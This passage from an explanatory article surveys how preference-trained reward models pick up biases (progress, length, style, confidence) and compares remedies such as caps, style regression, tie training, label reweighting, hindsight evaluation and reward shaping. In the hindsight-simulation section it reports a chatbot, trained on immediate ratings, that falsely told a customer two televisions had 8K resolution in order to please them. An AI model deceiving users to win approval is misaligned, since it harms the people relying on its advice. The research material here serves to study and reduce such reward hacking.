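Multiplying by the safety factor narrows the gap but leaves A ahead. The cap puts B ahead, and A can't regain the lead through more progress or better handling while its safety score stays below 0.34. RoboGrade instead subtracts a fixed penalty for harm, which extra milestones can offset.

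A cap makes the total score jump at its threshold. If A's safety score rose from 0.33 to 0.34, its total would rise from 0.34 to 0.53. Training would therefore favour attempts that are barely safe enough, and a small scoring error could decide the result. The cap can also hide improvement below the threshold. For example, A would get the same total with a safety score of 0.1 as with 0.3.

The cap also works only if the safety score reflects the harm. In the paper, these scores come from the simulator's records of contacts and movements. The tests on RoboGrade suggest that a developer who relied on an AI model to watch real videos would miss much of the damage.

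Predicting the scores is harder for the paper's own reward model because it uses imagined videos, which another model generates to show what a planned set of actions would do. Given five candidate actions, it picked the best one 33% of the time from imagined videos and 51% of the time from recordings of what happened. The researchers therefore trained an auditor, a second, small model that estimates the risk that a high predicted score is badly wrong. A candidate replaces an existing training example only if its predicted score is more than 0.15 higher and the auditor's risk estimate is at most 0.5.

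In 384 test situations, choosing by predicted score alone led to 310 replacements, 219 of them worse than the examples they replaced. Adding the margin and the auditor reduced this to 111 replacements, 59 of them worse. Robot policies succeeded in 73.3% of simulated attempts when trained on the original examples, 74.2% after replacement by score alone, and 76.3% after replacement with both safeguards.

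On a real robot, the safeguards raised the number of selected recordings that showed a completed task from 45 to 47 out of 60. The number completed cleanly, without a collision, a wrong object or an unnecessary recovery, rose from 35 to 42. Quality of execution improved more than task completion, though 60 selections is a small sample.

Training the reward model on all five scores and the total gave a success rate of 76.3%, compared with 74.6% for training on the total alone. Both versions learned from totals with the same caps, so the comparison supports training on the separate scores but doesn't show how much the caps contributed.

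### Subtracting the effect of style

If a developer has only votes, a regression can estimate how much a feature affects them. Chatbot rankings do this with length and formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add a style term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred) = σ(r_A − r_B + γ × z)

Here r_A and r_B are the strengths of the two chatbots, z is the difference in style between their answers, and γ is the fitted effect of that difference. For length, z starts as the difference between the two lengths divided by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The regression estimates γ and the strengths together, and the ranking uses only the strengths, as if all answers had the same style.

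Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features, ahead of headers, lists and bold text. Its coefficient was 0.249, so a lead of one standard deviation in length gave an otherwise equal answer a 56% chance of winning. With style controlled, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same method on a contest in which ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model. Visitors compared these chatbots with one another and with NVIDIA's own version. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that weren't ties. Without style control, NVIDIA's version led the best agent-trained chatbot by 1,182 points to 1,161, which corresponds to winning about 53% of votes between them. With style control, its lead was 1,095 to 1,094.

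The agents then received the votes on their own chatbots and had three more days to improve the chatbots. The one trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash narrowed its gap to NVIDIA's from 207 points to 35, while its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. That gain remained after the control for length. The longer answers may have been better, since an answer of 61 tokens is often too short to be useful, or the control may not work well for such a large change in length.

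Li and colleagues warn about this uncertainty themselves. Length can accompany substance, as when a chatbot explains its reasoning step by step, and a regression on ordinary votes can't separate their effects.

### What the same regression would do to progress

A developer could replace z with the difference in progress. Removing the whole progress term would be a mistake because the owner does value progress. Suppose the fitted weights are 6 for progress and 1 for quality, but the owner wants them to be equal. The excess weight on progress is then 6 − 1 = 5. The table shows the scores for attempts A and B from the two-weight model, and for a robot that stands still and so does nothing wrong.

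| Reward | A (progress 0.8, quality 0.2) | B (0.6, 0.9) | Standing still (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| All progress removed | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Excess progress removed | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

With all progress removed, the best policy is to stand still. Removing only the excess puts B first, as the owner would.

This correction needs the owner's ratio and accurate quality scores. In the audit example with noisy scores, the noise made unbiased raters seem to weigh progress and quality at 2 and 1. A developer who trusted that result would subtract 1 from the progress weight of a reward model that was already right, leaving quality with twice the weight of progress.

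Some biases are easier to remove because nobody values the feature behind them. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) found that votes in one type of comparison favoured the answer on the left, and added a term to account for this. Tone is less clear-cut, since Arena warns that a positive tone may go with better answers. Progress is even harder to correct for, because the owner certainly values it.

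The size of an effect can also vary between tasks. In August 2025, Arena stopped using style control by default in its ranking of chatbots with web search, because style affected those votes differently. A developer who measured the excess weight on progress in table-clearing shouldn't assume it is the same for pouring soup.

### Reward models that separate length from quality

Style control changes a ranking, but a developer who trains on a reward has to change the reward itself. Most work on this problem concerns length. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trains a reward model so that its scores depend less on length. The correlation between score and length was 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared, and chatbots trained on the rewards did not lose ability in reasoning or knowledge. The remaining correlation may be appropriate, because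 some longer answers deserve higher scores.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) instead rescales rewards within a group of answers during training. Ordinary training doubled the average answer length of the model Qwen3-8B from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rescaling, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a test of chatbot answers, still rose from 77.2 to 92.8. Extra length can't explain that gain, but some other feature that appeals to the judge could.

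*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) reduces a model's reliance on misleading features by training it on ties. If two answers are equally good but differ in length, labeling them a tie teaches the model not to reward the extra length. The method picks the most useful ties from a fixed pool, so it needs fewer ties than methods that generate them in bulk.

Ties could also correct the weight on progress, if the developer chose the right pairs. Suppose the owner considers a conflict pair equal, where one attempt has progress of 0.8 and quality of 0.5, and the other has progress of 0.5 and quality of 0.8. A reward model that gives both attempts the same score must satisfy 0.3a − 0.3b = 0, so its weights on progress (a) and quality (b) must be equal. But if the developer labelled attempts of equal quality and different progress as ties, the reward model would learn to give progress no weight. Nobody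 appears to have tried correcting the weight this way with robots, and it would depend on the same quality scores as the audit.

A correction can fail on data unlike the data used to fit it. *One Bias After Another* (2026) applied a length correction to a reward model on a new set of answers, and the correlation between reward and length rose from 0.369 to 0.441.

Training can also exploit a very small remaining error. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found that a policy learns any dependence on length left in the reward, and that the strength of the correction determined whether answers got longer or shorter. A slightly weak correction can therefore lead to padding, and a slightly strong one to answers that are too short.

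### When one bias replaces another

A correction can change length as intended and still make the chatbot worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a reward that deducted points for every extra token. They ran the training four times at each of three penalty levels. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the highest penalty.

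| Measure after training | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Training without the penalty had left confidence and factual accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. Shortening the responses seems to have removed expressions of doubt, which reward models tend to score lower anyway.

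A correction for progress could fail in a similar way. If the new reward gives less weight to progress and more to careful handling, and the quality scorer rates slow movement as careful, the policy may learn to move more slowly than necessary.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that a test on a fixed set of answers can't always distinguish a successful correction from a shift to another bias or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer. The outcome depends on which answers the policy produces after training, and the fixed set may contain few like them.

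The researchers examined a published correction for length. Across all answers in a test set, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest of the five reward models favoured shorter answers after the correction. The comparison within prompts matters more because training also compares answers to the same prompt. When the researchers used one of the corrected models to pick the best of several answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

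None of the 30 earlier works they surveyed reported enough to rule out such a shift. They recommend applying the corrected reward to at least two starting policies, then checking the resulting answers for accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy. For a robot, the developer would repeat the audit on attempts by the newly trained policy and add features such as speed and hesitation.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

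Another approach leaves the reward model's design alone and reduces the influence of labels that look biased. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a version of the Bradley–Terry formula with a rationality parameter β, which describes how reliably a choice reflects the rater's real preference:

P(A preferred) = σ(β × (r_A − r_B))

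Developers normally give every comparison the same β. Horter and colleagues have a language model estimate the probability D that the chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias, and then set

β = σ(k × (θ − D))

The threshold θ sets how suspicious a choice must look before it loses influence, and k sets how sharply the influence drops. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95, while one with a D of 0.9 gets a β of 0.02.

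This can let a minority of good labels outweigh a biased majority. Suppose three raters make a biased choice and one doesn't. If each biased choice gets a β of 0.1 and the other gets 0.9, the three biased choices have a combined initial pull of 0.3 on the reward model, compared with 0.9 for the good one.

The method depends on judging each choice rather than the question. A good answer to a question that misleads most people is especially informative, and reducing the weight of every answer to that question would lose that information.

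The main test used multiple-choice questions designed to trigger 29 cognitive biases. The researchers simulated the raters by labelling the biased answer as preferred in a fixed share of cases. The table shows how often the trained model gave the unbiased answer. Before training, it did so 42.4% of the time.

| Biased labels for each unbiased one | Same β for all labels | Adjusted β |
|---|---|---|
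| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The model's score on a separate truthfulness test barely changed. The reduction in bias depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 biases the judge identified with more than 85% accuracy, the share of unbiased answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point.

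Progress bias would be a harder case. Each test question had a least biased answer, and the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge's systematic errors. With robots, the attempt that got further is often the right choice, so a judge can't treat choosing it as a sign of bias. The judge would need to know how much quality the rater gave up and how much the owner would have accepted losing, which again requires good quality scores.

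If a judge discounted every vote for the robot that got further, it would distort the learned reward. In the two-weight example, unbiased raters choose attempt A 27% of the time. If those votes counted for a tenth as much, A's share would fall below 4%, and the reward model would give quality far more weight than the owner intended.

Horter and colleagues also acknowledge a risk of paternalism, because the method lets a language model override what people said they wanted. They respond that the method applies only where psychologists have long shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is weaker for progress bias, since the psychology experiments only suggest by analogy that raters have it.

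### Judging after the consequences

Raters who can't see a fault may recognise its effects later. In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*; Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), evaluators see the simulated consequences of a chatbot's advice before they judge it.

In the main setting, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features of three products, but the customer can't. The customer asks questions, then buys one product or none. Under the usual method, the evaluator judges the chatbot right after this decision. Under RLHS, the evaluator first learns whether the product met the requirement.

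A language model simulated the customers and evaluators during training, supplying 10,000 comparisons for each task. During training on immediate judgements, satisfaction rose while the real value of the advice fell. One chatbot trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. The chatbot trained with hindsight said that none of the televisions had it.

The researchers then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people. Participants rated the chatbot from 1 to 5 after deciding what to buy, and again after those who bought something had learned whether it met their requirement. A purchase that failed the requirement was worth −1, and buying nothing was worth 0. A suitable purchase was worth up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

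| Measure | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so people couldn't tell at the time which chatbot was misleading them. Closer attention wouldn't have helped, because the information wasn't on the screen. An agent that merges two customer lists incorrectly poses a similar problem, and a rater could judge it better after seeing the mailing go to the wrong people.

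The most important requirement is that the chatbot's words can't influence the simulation, because the chatbot then gains nothing by making the future sound better than it is. The simulated outcome doesn't have to be perfectly accurate, but a simulator that leaves out a type of harm gives raters no reason to penalise that harm. For example, a robot simulator in which cups never crack would make careless handling look harmless however far ahead it ran. Liang and colleagues also caution that long tasks with many stages may need a more elaborate simulation.

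Seeing outcomes could also increase outcome bias. If raters saw one outcome for each comparison, most would still prefer the earlier example's fast robot, which occasionally breaks expensive plates. More votes wouldn't help, because a vote doesn't record the size of the loss. The developer would have to show each rater many outcomes together, or ask for a rating that reflects the cost.

### Using preferences only as shaping

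A developer who can't trust the preference labels can still use them to speed up learning, provided they don't define the goal. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, had a small AI model compare pairs of images from a simulated robot task and choose the one closer to the goal. They fitted a score r to these choices in the usual way, but used it only as the potential in reward shaping:

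Φ(s) = 0.9 × σ(r(s)), with Φ = 0 in the final state

The task's own reward is 1 when the object is in its goal position and 0 otherwise. By the shaping theorem, adding the change in Φ leaves the best policies unchanged, no matter how wrong the labels are. The factor of 0.9 keeps the potential below the reward for success. If a task ends at the goal, a robot whose potential is 0.9 just before finishing still gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for the last step.

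The researchers compared this with adding the learned score directly to the task reward. The table shows the results for five tasks, relative to training on the task reward alone.

| Task | Correct labels | Score added directly | Score used as shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a window | 55% | Faster learning | Faster learning |
| Pressing a button | 59% | Interfered with learning | Faster learning |
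| Turning on a light | 60% | Interfered with learning | Faster learning |
| Turning on a burner | 70% | Interfered with learning | Faster learning |
| Opening a microwave | 75% | Faster learning | Faster learning |

Label accuracy doesn't predict when adding the score directly will do harm. Adding it directly worked with 55% accuracy on one task and failed with 70% on another, so a developer can't make this method safe just by setting a minimum accuracy. On two other tasks, the labels were no better than chance, and shaping helped only slightly.

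Müller and Kudenko then replaced the AI model with a program whose accuracy they could set exactly. At each setting, they trained a robot 20 times to open a door. When every label was wrong, the shaping reward steered the robot away from the goal. The robot learned more slowly at first than without shaping, but it still learned to open the door. Learning speed began to improve clearly at about 60% accuracy.

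Bad labels therefore waste time and the computing used to produce them. On a real robot, the extra practice also causes wear and breakages. The theorem guarantees which policies are best, but not that a robot will find one in the time available. In some runs without shaping, the robot never reached the goal by chance and learned nothing.

Shaping also can't fix the task reward. In these tasks, the simulator tracks the door's exact position, but a robot that slams the door open gets as much reward as one that opens it gently, even if every rater dislikes slamming. An owner who cares about the door has to add a penalty to the task reward, such as a capped score based on contact sensors.

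Few tasks that need human preferences have a reward that reliable. The method also has no effect on a chatbot that gets one reward per answer. Lamparth and colleagues point out that shaping then changes the reward of every answer to a prompt by the same amount, so it can't affect which answer scores highest.

### Matching remedies to causes

The right remedy depends on where the extra weight on progress came from. The last column of the table lists what the developer must be able to trust.

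| Source of the extra weight | Suitable remedies | What has to be reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A stated trade-off, or separate scores with caps | The owner's rule |
| Visibility | Another camera, markers for collisions, or judging after the consequences | The sensors or the simulation |
| Judgement | Training for raters, less weight for suspect labels, or subtracting the excess | The quality scores |
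| Algorithm | Videos of failures, ties between conflicting attempts, or shaping | The added labels, or the task reward for shaping |

It makes sense to check first whether raters could see the faults, because raters who miss faults vote the same way as raters who forgive them. If raters didn't notice a lid hitting a bowl, a language model checking their votes for bias against the same video would probably miss the collision too and leave the votes at full weight. Subtracting the excess reward for progress might correct the average, but it would penalise a robot that cleared the bowl as much as one that hit it. A second camera would let raters see which robot hit the bowl.

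If the raters saw the collision and their instructions put completion first, their votes are correct by that standard. The owner must then decide whether the instructions were wrong. If they were, a one-sentence rewording of the question may not be enough, since it barely changed people's choices in the delivery game. Asking for a separate safety score would collect raters' judgments of safety without requiring them to ignore progress.

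If the raters chose the careful robot but the reward model still scores the other one higher, new instructions and cameras won't fix the problem. The developer needs to add training pairs in which progress and quality conflict, then test the resulting policy.
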